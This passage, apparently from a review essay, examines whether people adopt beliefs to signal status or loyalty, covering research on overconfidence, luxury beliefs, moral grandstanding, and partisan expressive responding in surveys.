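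A rare opinion can also make its holder look disloyal. People can avoid this by holding the group's own opinions more strongly than other members do. A vegetarian who also gives up eggs outdoes other vegetarians without giving them reason to doubt his loyalty.

### Rare opinions and rare information

If Hanson is right that believing in alien UFOs can make someone look like an independent thinker, people should disagree with others more when they want to impress. Griskevicius, Goldstein and colleagues (2006) tested this in *Going Along Versus Going Alone* by putting some participants in a romantic frame of mind, which made women more likely to conform to a group's preferences and men less likely to. The men dissented mainly when it made them unique, rather than part of a small minority, and when the question was a matter of taste, so nobody could prove them wrong.

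The pattern fits signalling theory well, but the method is doubtful. Shanks, Vadillo and colleagues could not reproduce similar findings that romantic thoughts make men take more risks and spend more on showy goods (*Romance, Risk, and Replication*, 2015).

In *Too special to be duped*, Imhoff and Lamberty (2017) made up a conspiracy theory and told some participants that most people in a survey accepted it, and others that only a minority did. Participants who were already inclined towards conspiracy theories believed it more when they thought that few others did. Someone who wanted to fit in would have done the opposite. But the researchers were the participants' only audience, so they may have wanted to feel special rather than to appear special to others.

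*Deeply Rational Reasons for Irrational Beliefs* (2022) proposes that an irrational belief can help a person gain prestige by serving as rare and valued information. A person who alone seems to know about a hidden danger is worth listening to, and a false story is easier to keep exclusive than a true one because nobody else can discover it independently. The proposal is theoretical, but researchers could test it against the loyalty account. People who tell a story to gain prestige should lose interest in it once everybody knows it, whereas people who tell it to show loyalty should keep repeating it.

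### Overconfidence and status

The best evidence that a belief about one's own ability brings status comes from six studies in *A status-enhancement account of overconfidence* (Anderson, Brion and colleagues, 2012). In one study, about 240 business students in project teams marked the names they recognised on a list of historical figures, events and books. The researchers had invented some of the items, such as "Queen Shaddock", to identify students who claimed knowledge they didn't have. At the end of the semester, the students who had claimed to recognise the most invented items had the highest status in their teams.

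Teammates mistook overconfident people's confidence for competence. Overconfident people spoke more, sounded surer of themselves and seemed more relaxed, much as able people do. A benefit alone doesn't make a belief a signal, so Anderson and his colleagues also studied motives. People who wanted status more were more overconfident, and experimentally strengthening this desire increased their overconfidence. Few studies of signalling beliefs test both the benefit and the motive.

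Kennedy, Anderson and Moore (2013) found in *When overconfidence is revealed to others* that groups still thought well of members whose overconfidence had been exposed. But in *Is overconfidence a social liability?*, Tenney, Meikle and colleagues (2019) found that people who had expressed their confidence in words lost standing when they performed badly. Those who had shown it only by their manner, which makes no claim that others can check, kept their advantage.

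Williams classes people's inflated opinions of themselves as beliefs they benefit from spreading, not as signals. On his view, the overconfident student is in effect trying to persuade her teammates that she is able, and she is more persuasive if she believes it herself. The experiments don't clearly distinguish this explanation from signalling, because a confident manner could serve either purpose.

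### Leaders who wrongly suspect a plot

Leaders may also want to look tough. In *Sharing conspiracy theories and staying in power*, Cao, van Prooijen and van Vugt (2026) report four experiments, with 1,437 Americans in total, on what happens to a leader's reputation when the leader's conspiracy theory turns out to be false.

In the first experiment, 376 participants imagined that they belonged to an Amazonian tribe in competition with another tribe, and that venomous snakes had killed several of their people. Their leader, Aru, either accused the rival tribe of sending the snakes or said that the snakes had come by accident. Participants then learned the true cause and rated Aru on seven-point scales:

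| Aru's explanation | True cause | Average dominance rating |
| --- | --- | --- |
| The rivals sent the snakes | The rivals sent them | 5.6 |
| The rivals sent the snakes | Accident | 5.3 |
| Accident | Accident | 5.4 |
| Accident | The rivals sent them | 4.4 |

Aru looked less dominant only after missing a real plot. Suppose a leader in this position cares only about looking dominant and thinks there is a 10% chance of a plot. Accusing the rivals would earn an average rating of 0.1 × 5.6 + 0.9 × 5.3 = 5.33, and calling the deaths an accident would earn 0.1 × 4.4 + 0.9 × 5.4 = 5.30. The accusation's rating is slightly higher, so even a small chance of a plot is enough to make it worthwhile.

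A leader who wants to look competent has a much better reason to be accurate. Participants rated leaders who were right 5.7 for competence on average and leaders who were wrong 4.0, with little difference according to which explanation the leader had chosen. Such a leader should therefore give roughly whichever explanation is more likely. How far a signalling motive pulls people away from the evidence depends on the trait they want to display.

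The other experiments compared only leaders who were wrong. When the tribes were in conflict, a leader who made a false accusation scored 5.1 for dominance and one who missed a plot scored 4.2. When the tribes had no contact, the scores were 4.9 and 4.6, which was not a statistically significant difference. The false accuser also looked less competent in that case, at 3.8 against 4.4. Cao and colleagues found a similar pattern in a story about a company whose computer system failed, where the company suspected of a cyberattack was either a competitor or a partner. In a wartime story, the gap in dominance was 0.9 points when the group could lose the war by missing a plot and 0.5 points when it had ammunition to spare. False accusers always looked less warm.

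Cao and colleagues favour error management theory as the explanation. It holds that when one kind of mistake is much more harmful than another, people evolve or learn to risk the less harmful one. Followers in a conflict may forgive false alarms because a missed plot could destroy them. But it is easy to look better than a leader who has just overlooked an enemy attack. Leaders who falsely alleged a plot looked no more dominant than leaders who had correctly blamed an accident, and during conflict participants did not clearly prefer them as leaders to those who had missed a plot. The stories were also about fictional leaders with no party, so they can't show whether supporters and opponents of a real politician would react differently.

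### Faith and moral character

Even a common belief can improve someone's moral reputation. Dayer, Aswamenakul and colleagues (2024), in *Intuitive moral bias favors the religiously faithful*, told 744 Americans and 358 New Zealanders about one of two men. One had cared for stray animals as a child and now brought food and clothes to homeless people every week. The other had tortured animals and later murdered five homeless people.

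Participants then chose whether the man was more likely to be "a teacher" or a teacher with a particular attitude to God. For half of them this teacher believed in God, and for the other half he did not. "A teacher" is always the correct answer, because every teacher who believes in God is also a teacher. People tend to get such questions wrong when the extra detail fits their picture of the person, so their mistakes reveal what they associate with faith:

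| Detail added to "teacher" | Helper, US | Helper, New Zealand | Killer, US | Killer, New Zealand |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Believes in God | 60% | 49% | 18% | 27% |
| Does not believe in God | 4% | 5% | 64% | 45% |

The figures are the estimated shares of participants who wrongly chose the more detailed answer. They can't just reflect how common believers are, because the pattern reversed for the killer. Dayer and colleagues found the association even among participants with little faith, though it was stronger among the devout.

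Someone who professes a belief in God can therefore gain a moral reputation, even in a fairly secular country. That reputation may be undeserved, since Dayer and colleagues consider it unclear whether religious people really are more helpful. Their experiments don't show that anyone believes in God to gain a moral reputation.

### Outrage when nobody is watching

There is better evidence that anger at wrongdoing is an accurate signal. In *Third-party punishment as a costly signal of trustworthiness* (2016), Jordan, Hoffman and colleagues let people pay to punish a stranger who had refused to share money with someone else. Observers trusted the punishers more, and the punishers did return more of the money entrusted to them. When people could also show their character by helping someone directly, they punished less, and observers learned less from whether they punished.

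In *Signaling when no one is watching*, Jordan and Rand (2020) tested whether reputation affects outrage even in private. They asked 8,440 anonymous participants how angry they were at a selfish person. Participants who also had a chance to share money with a third party, which would have been a better way to show that they could be trusted, reported less outrage. In further anonymous experiments with 6,076 people, those who could share also paid less to punish.

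An anonymous participant gains no reputation from being angry. Jordan and Rand suggest that people rely on a rule of thumb that someone is usually watching, so concern for reputation affects their feelings even when nobody is watching. Further analysis gave some evidence against another explanation, that participants who had kept their own money felt hypocritical about condemning selfishness.

These experiments measured anger and punishment rather than belief, though anger usually goes with a judgment that somebody did wrong. They also affect how researchers should test for signalling. If people react to reputation out of habit, they may do so even in private, so comparing public and private answers may miss the effect. Researchers could reveal it by offering some participants a better way to make the same impression.

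### Grandstanding and the charge of virtue signalling

In everyday arguments, accusing someone of "virtue signalling" when they condemn an injustice implies that they care more about looking good than about the injustice. *Moral Grandstanding*, by the philosophers Justin Tosi and Brandon Warmke (2016), develops a more careful version of this complaint. It defines grandstanding as contributing to a moral discussion largely because one wants others to think well of one's morals.

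Tosi and Warmke argue that the desire to look morally impressive changes what people say. People may join in a condemnation that others have already made, find moral problems where there are none, or claim that the answer is obvious to any decent person. They also try to outdo each other. If one person says that a politician should apologise, the next can show greater concern by demanding his resignation, and a third by demanding that he never hold office again. Each of them might have thought an apology sufficient if asked alone. Tosi and Warmke expect this to increase polarisation and cynicism about moral talk, and they think frequent outrage makes serious wrongs harder to recognise.

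In *Moral grandstanding in public discourse*, Grubbs, Warmke and colleagues (2019) looked for this motive in six American samples totalling nearly 6,800 people. They asked, for example, whether people shared their moral and political views to inspire others or to make those who disagreed feel bad. People with stronger grandstanding motives had more status-seeking personalities and reported more conflict over politics and morality. But these are correlations between self-reports, and a sincere campaigner also hopes to inspire others and gets into arguments.

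In *Virtue signalling is virtuous*, Levy (2021) accepts that people use moral talk to signal virtue but denies that this is a damaging criticism. He argues that showing commitment to shared norms is a central and legitimate function of moral talk, because people need to know whom they can cooperate with. A person can respond to concerns about her reputation without being a hypocrite, since Jordan and Rand's experiments suggest that the response may be automatic and the outrage real.

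Levy also defends people who join in after others have said the same thing. They show how many people agree and how confident those people are, even though they add no new argument. Philosophers call this higher-order evidence, meaning evidence about how well people have judged the evidence. If a hundred sensible people condemn an act that seemed harmless to you, you have some reason to reconsider.

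The strength of that reason depends on whether the hundred judged the act independently. If one person judged it and the other 99 joined in because silence would have looked bad, their agreement is little better evidence than one opinion. Levy is right that a signal can be honest and useful, but the more people grandstand in the way Tosi and Warmke describe, the less their agreement shows about the act.

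Accusations of virtue signalling may be so common because they deny that a moral stance is authentic, and so attack its power to bring status. De Groot (2026), in *When Moral Expression Becomes the New Luxury Signal*, summarises a review of research on conspicuous consumption which suggests that a moral stance brings status only if others see it as authentic and socially costly.

### Luxury beliefs

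The writer Rob Henderson argues that the rich used to display their position with expensive goods, but turned to opinions when more people could afford those goods. In an interview with Daniel Kennelly, *Status Anxiety and Social Class*, he defines luxury beliefs as opinions that give the upper class status while harming the lower classes. His best-known example is "defund the police". He argues that its rich supporters live in safe neighbourhoods, while poor people would suffer from any rise in crime.

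If this is right, people of higher status should hold such opinions more often, observers should associate the opinions with status, and people should express them more readily in front of others. Poor people should find it harder to bear the consequences of holding them. In *Luxury Beliefs are Like Possessions*, Henderson also predicts that people discard a luxury belief once it loses its social value.

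Some surveys support the claim about who holds luxury beliefs. *Yet another critique of luxury beliefs*, a LessWrong forum post, discusses a poll that Henderson cites, in which 32% of people earning at least $100,000 and 22% of those earning under $50,000 supported defunding the police. *Crime, Policing, and the Racial Divide on the Left*, from the Survey Center on American Life, reports that 71% of white liberals supported moving money from police budgets to social services, compared with 53% of Black Americans and 40% of Hispanic Americans. But this compares white liberals with Black and Hispanic Americans of all political views. In a March 2021 poll reported by Police Magazine, 28% of Black Americans supported the "defund the police" movement, compared with 18% of all respondents.

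Goldberg (2022), in *Is Defunding the Police a "Luxury Belief"?*, separated income from education and political views among Democrats in a large 2020 election survey. The table shows how many percentage points each difference added to support when the other two stayed the same:

| Difference between Democrats | Cut police spending | Cut police on the street by 10% | Both |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
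| Family income of $200,000 or more, not under $20,000 | 10.2 | 5.3 | 11.7 |
| Bachelor's degree, not high school only | 22.8 | 18.0 | 7.9 |
| Liberal, not moderate | 22.1 | 22.9 | 22.0 |

Income made some difference, but political views generally mattered more. If people become liberal partly to gain status, though, comparing people with the same politics will hide some of the effect. Goldberg's findings on crime are harder for Henderson to explain. Support for defunding should fall where people are in more danger, and it generally did among Black, Hispanic and Asian Democrats but not among white ones. Goldberg attributes this to moral conviction and feelings of collective guilt. Enke, Polborn and Wu (2025), in *Values as Luxury Goods and Political Behavior*, offer an explanation of the link with income that doesn't involve signalling, arguing that as voters get richer, they give more weight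 to their values relative to their material interests.

In *Luxury beliefs*, Samahita (2024) asked 299 Americans about twelve statements that commentators had called luxury beliefs, on subjects such as open borders, drugs and standardised tests. People earning $125,000 or more agreed with them 0.43 points less, on a seven-point scale, than people earning under $25,000. More educated people agreed slightly more, but the link was no longer significant after she controlled for politics and other differences.

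Observers didn't associate luxury beliefs with wealth either. They were 18 percentage points more likely to guess that someone was in the lowest income bracket if that person agreed with one than if the person held the opposite view. They were also 18 points more likely to guess that the person was still at college.

In a second experiment, Samahita told some of the 534 participants that a partner would see their answers and told the rest that their answers would stay private. Average agreement was only 0.03 points lower among those with an audience, and her data make an increase of much more than 0.1 points unlikely. But the partners were almost anonymous, and most participants didn't expect others to share most of these views, so this audience was very different from the one that students at an elite university face.

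Henderson could also reply that few of these participants were upper class by his definition, which requires attending an elite university and having a parent with a degree. *Yet another critique of luxury beliefs* estimates that roughly 1% of Americans qualify. Under this definition, Samahita's results don't refute the theory, but the polls Henderson cites also become nearly irrelevant. The post adds that the wealthiest 1% are more conservative than the public on taxes, regulation and welfare, and accuses Henderson of choosing opinions that annoy him and then looking for a link with income.

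The economist Bryan Caplan disputes that poor people can't afford such opinions. In *What's Really Wrong with "Luxury Beliefs"*, he grants that a policy may harm the poor more than the rich, but argues that a single vote almost never changes the outcome. Suppose that defunding the police would harm a poor voter by $10,000 and a rich one by $1,000, and that each has a one in ten million chance of deciding the vote. The expected cost of supporting it is then a tenth of a cent for the poor voter and a hundredth of a cent for the rich one. Even the larger amount is too small to keep poor people from sending the signal.

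Caplan accepts that opinions about how to live are different, because a person who thinks drugs are safe may take them, and rich parents can pay for treatment. But then we would expect poor people to avoid drugs more than rich people do, just as they buy fewer sports cars, whereas Henderson complains that the poor suffer more from such behaviour. A reader of the LessWrong post suggested a better version of the idea. Someone who talks casually about a danger shows that it doesn't threaten her, and a poorer person may keep quiet because objecting would reveal that it threatens him. Caplan's calculation doesn't apply to this version, because the harm comes from the conversation rather than the policy.

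In *Luxury Beliefs are Real*, Mounk discusses an objection by the writer Ruxandra Teslo, who asks readers to imagine a party where one guest mentions his children's exclusive private school and another says the police should be defunded. She thinks the first guest will obviously impress people more. Mounk replies that opinions affect status mainly among people of similar standing. A lawyer doesn't need them to outrank a postman, but he might use them to compete with a doctor whose children attend the same school. His reply is plausible, and it would explain why such opinions are common among students, who have few achievements to compare.

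Mounk nevertheless removes status from the definition of a luxury belief. For him, an opinion qualifies if the people who profess it are sheltered from its harmful effects, have therefore not thought about those effects, and would otherwise be much less likely to hold it. Such a belief is a cue that someone leads a sheltered life, but it need not be a signal.

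## Whether people believe what they profess

A guest who says at a party that the police should be defunded may mean it, or he may only be repeating what his friends say. Hanson's argument implies that he usually means it, because pretending is hard. Wernerfelt's argument applies whether or not he means it. Political scientists have spent two decades trying to find out whether sincerity or pretence is more common, mostly by asking Americans about facts on which the two parties disagree.

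### Four states behind one sentence

Suppose a Republican shopkeeper tells a pollster in 2024, with a Democrat in the White House, that the economy is failing. His answer could reflect at least four states of mind.

A shop owner who tells a survey that the economy is doing badly may be misreporting what he believes. If so, he thinks the economy is doing well, as his shop is, but wants the survey results to make the president look bad. Political scientists also call this partisan cheerleading.

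A man who dislikes the president may have had no opinion about the economy until a pollster asked. People often put an answer together from whatever comes to mind, and he may remember a closed factory sooner than his sister's new job. This process, called congenial inference, produces an answer that he means but that is gloomier than everything he has seen and heard would justify.

He may hold the sentence as something like an article of faith. He says it sincerely and would feel disloyal if he denied it, but he doesn't rely on it when he orders stock. Some philosophers think that much religious and political "belief" is a symbolic attitude of this kind.

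Or he may simply believe it.

| State | His answer if accuracy paid | What he does in his shop |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Misreporting | The economy is doing well | Orders more stock |
| Congenial inference | Less gloomy, if he thinks harder | Depends on what comes to mind that day |
| Symbolic attitude | Possibly less gloomy | Orders as usual |
| Ordinary belief | The economy is failing | Orders less stock |

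Expressive responding means giving survey answers that are more partisan than one's underlying perceptions, and it includes both misreporting and congenial inference. The difference matters outside surveys because a respondent who misreports knows the truth and can vote on it, while one who has made a congenial inference will probably make it again in the polling booth.

### A question with only one honest answer

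The clearest evidence of misreporting comes from a pair of photographs. On the first full day of Donald Trump's presidency in 2017, his press secretary claimed that the inauguration had drawn the largest audience ever. Pictures showed a much bigger crowd at Barack Obama's inauguration in 2009. Within days, Schaffner and Luks (2017), in *This is what Trump voters said when asked to compare his inauguration*, put the two pictures in front of 1,388 American adults. They asked half of them which picture came from which inauguration, and the other half simply which picture had more people in it. The table shows how many gave the wrong answer:

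| Question | Trump voters | Clinton voters | Non-voters |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Which inauguration is which? | 41% | 8% | 21% |
| Which photo has more people? | 15% | 2% | 3% |

When respondents are grouped by party instead of vote, about 15% of Republicans and 4% of Democrats picked the plainly smaller crowd as the larger one. Anyone who looked could see the answer, so the difference is hard to explain unless some Republicans knew which crowd was larger and chose the other.

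Comparing the two questions also gives a rough idea of how common misreporting is relative to honest error. Trump voters' error rate was 20 percentage points higher than non-voters' on the first question and 12 points higher on the second. The extra 8 points on the first question may come from people who hadn't seen the pictures before and assumed that their candidate had drawn the larger crowd.

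Ross and Levy (2023), in *Expressive responding in support of Donald Trump*, repeated the test more than two years after the inauguration and found the same effect, but smaller. Dolan (2024), in *Expressive responding*, reports that Ross and Levy surveyed 1,018 people in October 2019, and that strong Republicans chose the wrong picture more often than people who only leaned Republican. Those who chose it were also more likely to agree that Obama is the Antichrist. Some of them may just enjoy giving outrageous answers to surveys, which would make their answers a poor guide to how other Republicans answer less absurd questions.

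Researchers can also detect misreporting by comparing survey answers with official records. After Trump attacked postal voting in 2020, a sizeable share of Florida Republicans whose records showed that they usually voted by post said in a survey that they usually voted in person. Forgetting may explain some of these answers, but probably not all, because the records covered several elections and the errors matched what the party's leaders were saying.

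These cases show that some people misreport their beliefs, but not that most do. Respondents faced no penalty for lying about the crowd, yet 85% of Trump voters gave the accurate answer. Misreporting may be more common on vaguer subjects, where people can do it without contradicting a picture in front of them.

### What changes when researchers discourage posing

Most political claims are harder to check than the size of a crowd in a photograph, so researchers compare people's ordinary answers with answers given under conditions that discourage insincerity. Most often they pay for correct answers. Sometimes they ask people to be honest or to promise to be. They may also let people first answer the question they would rather have been asked. For example, a diner who had terrible food and excellent service may call the service terrible if the restaurant asks only about service, but will rate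 it fairly after complaining about the food.

A list experiment estimates how many people agree with a sensitive statement while hiding individual answers. Researchers give one group three other statements and ask each person only how many they agree with. A second group gets the same three plus the sensitive one. If people in the first group agree with 1.2 statements on average and those in the second with 1.6, about 40% must agree with the sensitive statement.

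Across 44 American studies, with about 71,000 respondents and 242 questions, the average gap between Democrats and Republicans covered about 19% of the answer scale. When researchers used one of the methods for detecting or discouraging expressive responding, it covered about 14%. So roughly a quarter of the measured disagreement disappeared. The main methods differed a good deal:

| Method | Average fall in the partisan gap |
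| --- | --- |
| Paying for correct answers | About 6 points |
| Asking for honesty, or a promise of it | About 2 points |
| Asking the question people want to answer | About 2 points |
| List experiments | None detected |

Payment has the largest effect, but not necessarily because it is the best way to get sincere answers. Three experiments compared payment directly with a request for honesty, and payment worked no better in two of them but much better in the third, by Rathje and colleagues. There is also no good evidence that larger payments have more effect than smaller ones.

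Strong partisans did not clearly exaggerate more than other people, as might be expected if people exaggerate to show loyalty. The gap shrank by about 3 points among people who only lean towards a party, 4 among weak partisans and 5 among strong ones, but these differences were not statistically significant. Strong partisans also disagreed more to begin with, so in proportion they were hardly more affected than anyone else. Better-educated people didn't exaggerate more either, although they should know which answer suits their party. Williams might reply that insecure members, rather than strong ones, need to prove their loyalty, and these studies did not measure insecurity.

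Wernerfelt used the claim that Trump really won the 2020 election as his example of a statement whose sincerity doesn't matter. Researchers tested whether people who endorse the claim believe it, using two appeals to honesty, a list experiment and two ways of letting people express some other sentiment instead. None of the five methods showed that people were endorsing the claim without believing it.

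### Claims nobody has heard before

Most of these studies ask about things that were in the news, so respondents could know the accurate answer and hide it. In *Partisan belief in new misinformation is resistant to accuracy incentives*, Stein, Keuschnigg and van de Rijt (2024) tested people on claims they couldn't already know to be true or false. They took 20 politically charged findings from academic journals, summarised each in a tweet-length message, and altered half of them to contradict the evidence. Liberal and conservative participants had to "share" the messages they thought true and "discard" the rest.

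In the first experiment, with 350 people, half received a fixed fee. The others also gained 10 cents for each correct decision and lost 10 cents for each mistake. The second experiment, with 402 people, raised the stakes to $1.50 each way. The table shows how much more often people accepted messages that suited their politics than messages that didn't, in percentage points:

| Messages | Fixed fee | Paid for accuracy |
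| --- | --- | --- |
| 10 cents at stake, true messages | 28 | 19 |
| 10 cents at stake, false messages | 26 | 17 |
| $1.50 at stake, true messages | 30 | 26 |
| $1.50 at stake, false messages | 31 | 22 |

Payment reduced the gap, but 66% of it remained in the first experiment and 78% in the second.

The failure of the larger payment is informative. Imagine a participant who gets 50 cents' worth of pleasure from supporting his side, and who thinks there is only a 20% chance that a flattering message is true. With 10 cents at stake, sharing it instead of discarding it loses him 12 cents on average, so he shares it anyway. With $1.50 at stake it loses him $1.80, so he should stop. If many participants had been like him, the second experiment should have removed much more of the gap than the first, and it didn't. (The two experiments recruited from different websites, so the comparison isn't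 perfect.)

Participants may have had no real opinion and chosen according to their politics. To test this, Stein and colleagues gave 592 people different rewards. In one version, sharing a true message earned 50 cents, sharing a false one lost $1.50, and discarding a message was free. Someone trying to maximize earnings should share a message only if at least 75% sure it is true, because at that point the expected gain (0.75 × 50 cents) equals the expected loss (0.25 × $1.50). Payment reduced the gap by 39% for true messages and 44% for false ones, but most of it remained, so many participants were apparently confident in claims they had first seen a few seconds earlier.

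That confidence is easier to understand if the claims fitted what people already thought, since they judged the new messages by their existing opinions. A conservative who believes that immigration raises crime, for example, has some reason to accept a new finding that it does.

Researchers can also ask people whether they have heard unfamiliar claims. In *Self-Reported Exposure and Beliefs About Misinformation Across a U.S. Presidential Election Cycle*, Garrett, Bond and Nisbet (2025) invented plausible falsehoods, some critical of Democrats and some of Republicans, and included them in eight waves of a survey during and after the 2020 election. Nobody could have heard these stories, so a person who reports hearing mainly the ones that embarrass the other party is either pretending or misremembering in a way that favours their own side.

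Most people said they had not seen the invented claims and did not believe them, according to CCPP's *Do People Really Believe the Election Falsehoods They Share?*, a summary from the Northwestern University research centre that Nisbet directs. Partisan bias grew as election day approached and fell soon after. The summary attributes the increase to motivated reasoning, though people also have more reason to cheer for their side in the last week of a campaign.

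### Temperatures, prices and growth

Paying people for accurate answers seems to matter more on some subjects than on others. In *Do you really believe that?*, Farjam and Bravo (2024) asked 902 Americans about either global warming or race and crime. The global warming group first said how far they agreed that American temperatures had "increased drastically" over the last hundred years, and Democrats agreed more than Republicans. They then estimated how much warmer a particular state had become between the 1950s and the 2010s, earning $2 for an exact answer, less 10 cents for each tenth of a degree of error. The two parties' estimates did not differ significantly.

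The experiment can't separate the effect of the money from the effect of asking for a number, because the two questions were different. A Republican and a Democrat can both think that Ohio has warmed by 1.5 degrees and disagree about whether that is drastic. The result therefore doesn't show that Republicans accept the warming when money is at stake and deny it otherwise.

On race and crime, the parties differed both in their opinions and in their paid estimates of how murder rates vary between states, although a formal test did not find a significant difference between this subject and warming. Farjam and Bravo also paid participants to guess what a supporter of the other party had estimated. Participants expected a disagreement on warming that did not exist. They seem to have judged their opponents by what opponents say in public, as they would if they took those statements at face value.

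After Trump won the 2024 election, Democrats became much gloomier about the economy and Republicans much more cheerful, and it seemed doubtful that both had sincerely changed their minds. *Expressive responding not to blame for partisan economic views after Trump win* (Dolan, 2025) describes a study in which the political scientist Matthew Graham asked more than 2,800 people to predict growth, unemployment and inflation figures that the government had not yet published. He offered some of them $2 for a correct prediction. Republicans were more optimistic than Democrats by 0.44 standard deviations without the offer and by 0.38 with it, and the change in the gap was small enough to be due to chance.

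The offer of payment led people to spend longer on the questions and look up more information, but the reasons they wrote down were much the same as those of people who were not paid. This makes misreporting an unlikely explanation and suggests that slightly more effort does little to correct biased reasoning.

Rholes and Wabitsch (2026), in *When Talk Isn't Cheap*, reached nearly the opposite conclusion about the same months. They asked Americans in September 2024 and again in March 2025 to forecast inflation over the next year. Some would receive a fixed $4 a year later, and others up to $10 depending on how accurate they turned out to be. By a measure that compares all the answers from each party, the money removed 75% of the partisan gap before the election and 66% after it. Rholes and Wabitsch conclude that most of the disagreement is cheap talk. The forecasts from March 2025 show where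 the change came from:

| | Mean, fixed fee | Mean, paid for accuracy | Median, fixed fee | Median, paid for accuracy |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Democrats | 14.9% | 6.3% | 5.0% | 4.0% |
| Republicans | −1.6% | −0.6% | 1.8% | 2.0% |

With payment, the gap between the means fell from 16.5 points to 6.9, but the gap between the medians, which extreme answers hardly affect, fell only from 3.2 to 2.0. Payment therefore mainly removed extreme forecasts. Some of these may have been careless rather than partisan, since before the election payment also reduced the average forecast of Independents, who had no party to support, from 8.4% to 3.4%. But carelessness can't be the whole explanation, because the extreme forecasts came mostly from whichever party was out of power, both before and after the presidency changed hands.

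The two studies therefore agree more than their conclusions suggest. Ordinary Democrats and Republicans did expect different things from the economy in the spring of 2025, and a minority expressed their feelings by entering extremely large numbers as their answers.

*Economic evaluations and partisan faultfinding*, a study of daily Gallup polls, finds that politics affects how people describe their own finances less than how they describe the national economy. Hanson would predict this, since a household that misjudges its own income soon suffers the consequences.

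### What payment can and cannot show

When paying for correct answers narrows a partisan gap, some people must have been able to give a less partisan answer, but they may not have been lying before. A shopkeeper who first answered from a gloomy memory might try harder for $2 and remember good news, such as his sister's job. The political scientists Erik Peterson and Shanto Iyengar tried to distinguish lying from lack of effort by letting participants choose information to help them answer. Payment narrowed the gap but did not change which information participants chose, which suggests that the narrowing came from less misreporting rather than more effort. Few other experiments include such a check.

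Payment can also make people look less sincere than they are. Researchers pay for answers that match an official source, so a man who is convinced the government falsifies its unemployment figures will earn more by giving the official figure than the one he believes. Others may look up the answer, which they can't do if the question is about the future.

The gap that remains when people are paid for correct answers is not all sincere either. Some people may value loyalty more than the bonus. Others may hold the belief sincerely but only as a symbolic attitude, and nobody knows how payment affects such attitudes. These people might change their answers at once because the question has become practical, or they might feel that changing an answer for $2 would be a betrayal.

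Malka and Adelman (2022), in *Expressive Survey Responding*, doubt that the distinction between sincere and insincere answers has much political importance. They find the evidence of insincerity on divisive matters "limited and ambiguous", and they object to the comforting idea that people who misreport their beliefs will act on the truth when it matters. People often use factual claims as interchangeable justifications for an allegiance they already have. If they are paid to drop one claim, they will find another and vote the same way. Someone who said the 2020 election was stolen without believing it might still have marched on the Capitol.

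They may be right about voting, but such a person shouldn't be counted as a believer just because he behaves like one. Whether he believes the claim also affects what could change his mind. Evidence about the vote count might persuade a sincere believer, but it would tell nothing new to a man who already knows that his candidate lost.

### Public and private opinions

Anonymous surveys are unlikely to reveal much social pressure, because nobody the respondents know will see their answers. List experiments may find so little of it because they add secrecy to surveys that are already anonymous.

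In *Private Truths, Public Lies* (1995), the economist Timur Kuran defines preference falsification as misrepresenting what one wants because of perceived social pressure. It resembles misreporting in surveys, but the motive is usually fear of disapproval rather than the pleasure of cheering for one's side. Kuran applied the idea to communist Eastern Europe, where governments that had seemed secure collapsed within weeks in 1989.

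Suppose ten people all privately reject their group's creed, but each will say so only after a certain number of others have. The first person needs nobody to go before him, the second and third each need two people, the fourth needs three, the fifth four, and so on up to the tenth, who needs nine. The first speaks up, but nobody follows, so the other nine still appear to accept the creed. Now suppose the second person becomes slightly braver and needs only one. She joins the first, the two of them are enough for the third, and the rest follow in turn until all ten have renounced the creed, without any change in their private opinions.

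In a group like this, the professed belief marks members even though none of them holds it. Signalling theory can explain why they profess it, but Hanson's claim that social rewards distort what people really think would be false of all ten members.

The economist Luca Braghieri tested whether something similar happens at American universities. In *Political Correctness, Social Image, and Information Transmission* (2024), he compared students' private answers to sensitive social and political questions with the answers they gave when they expected other students to see them. The two differed, and the public answers revealed less about what the students thought. Other students only partly allowed for this, so they misjudged what their fellow students believed.

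Samahita's experiment on luxury beliefs found that an audience had almost no effect, but her participants answered in front of a nearly anonymous partner. Braghieri's students belonged to a real community whose opinion of them mattered. The different results suggest that people adjust what they say when they will meet their listeners again. Neither experiment shows how long people can keep saying something in public before they start to believe it.

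### The Trinity and the light switch

Putting money at stake or letting people answer in private can help show whether they mean what they say. These methods don't show whether a sincere profession of faith expresses the same kind of mental state as a belief about where the keys are.

In *The Trinity and the Light Switch*, the philosopher Van Leeuwen distinguishes "groupish" beliefs from "mundane" ones. He grew up in the Christian Reformed Church in Michigan, where belief mattered more than anything else in deciding who belonged. His boyhood belief that God is Father, Son and Holy Spirit was groupish, and it helps explain why he was a member of the church. His belief that a certain switch is connected to the light is mundane, and it explains why his hand moves to the wall when the room is dark.

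A mundane belief has to be largely true to be useful. Someone who is wrong about which switch works the light might turn on the waste disposal unit instead. A groupish belief has to be distinctive, like any identity marker, and true beliefs tend not to be, because outsiders can discover them too. Van Leeuwen therefore expects the mind to treat the two kinds differently. When the person hears the waste disposal unit, he stops believing that the switch works the light, and he can't choose to go on believing it. But people talk of choosing a faith, and a loyal member is supposed to keep it whatever the evidence. A groupish belief also leads to acts such as reciting a creed, which the congregation values for its own sake and which would be just as successful if the creed were false.

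According to Van Leeuwen, most theorists of social belief assume that belief is a single attitude, shaped partly by evidence and partly by social pressure, which guides action in the same way whatever produced it. Funkhouser's view that signalling beliefs are genuine beliefs fits this description. Van Leeuwen instead proposes that people have two kinds of attitude, like two maps, and use only one to find their way around.

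If he is right, people can after all keep accurate beliefs (Hanson's parka) under the ones they display (the bikini), as Yudkowsky's man with the dragon does. But a groupish believer sincerely holds an attitude that isn't meant for prediction, so he isn't necessarily pretending or confused.

Levy disagrees. In *Religious Beliefs Are Factual Beliefs* (2017), he answered an earlier version of the theory, in which Van Leeuwen called the religious attitude "credence" and argued that it guides people in religious settings but not elsewhere. Levy replied that this doesn't separate religious beliefs from ordinary ones, which also sometimes fail to guide people. For example, a woman who knows that the library closes early on Wednesdays may still go there on a Wednesday evening after it has closed.

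Levy also helped to repeat the inauguration experiment. The two positions are consistent, because a Republican who points to the emptier photograph does not believe, in either an ordinary or a symbolic sense, that it shows more people, while a churchgoer who recites the creed may well believe every word.

One of Van Leeuwen's typical examples of a groupish belief, that vaccines cause autism, is often mundane by his own definition. Parents who accept the claim often refuse to have their children vaccinated. They are trying to protect their children, and they succeed only if the claim is true. Van Leeuwen allows that the two kinds of belief overlap, and the overlap includes some of the most harmful beliefs.

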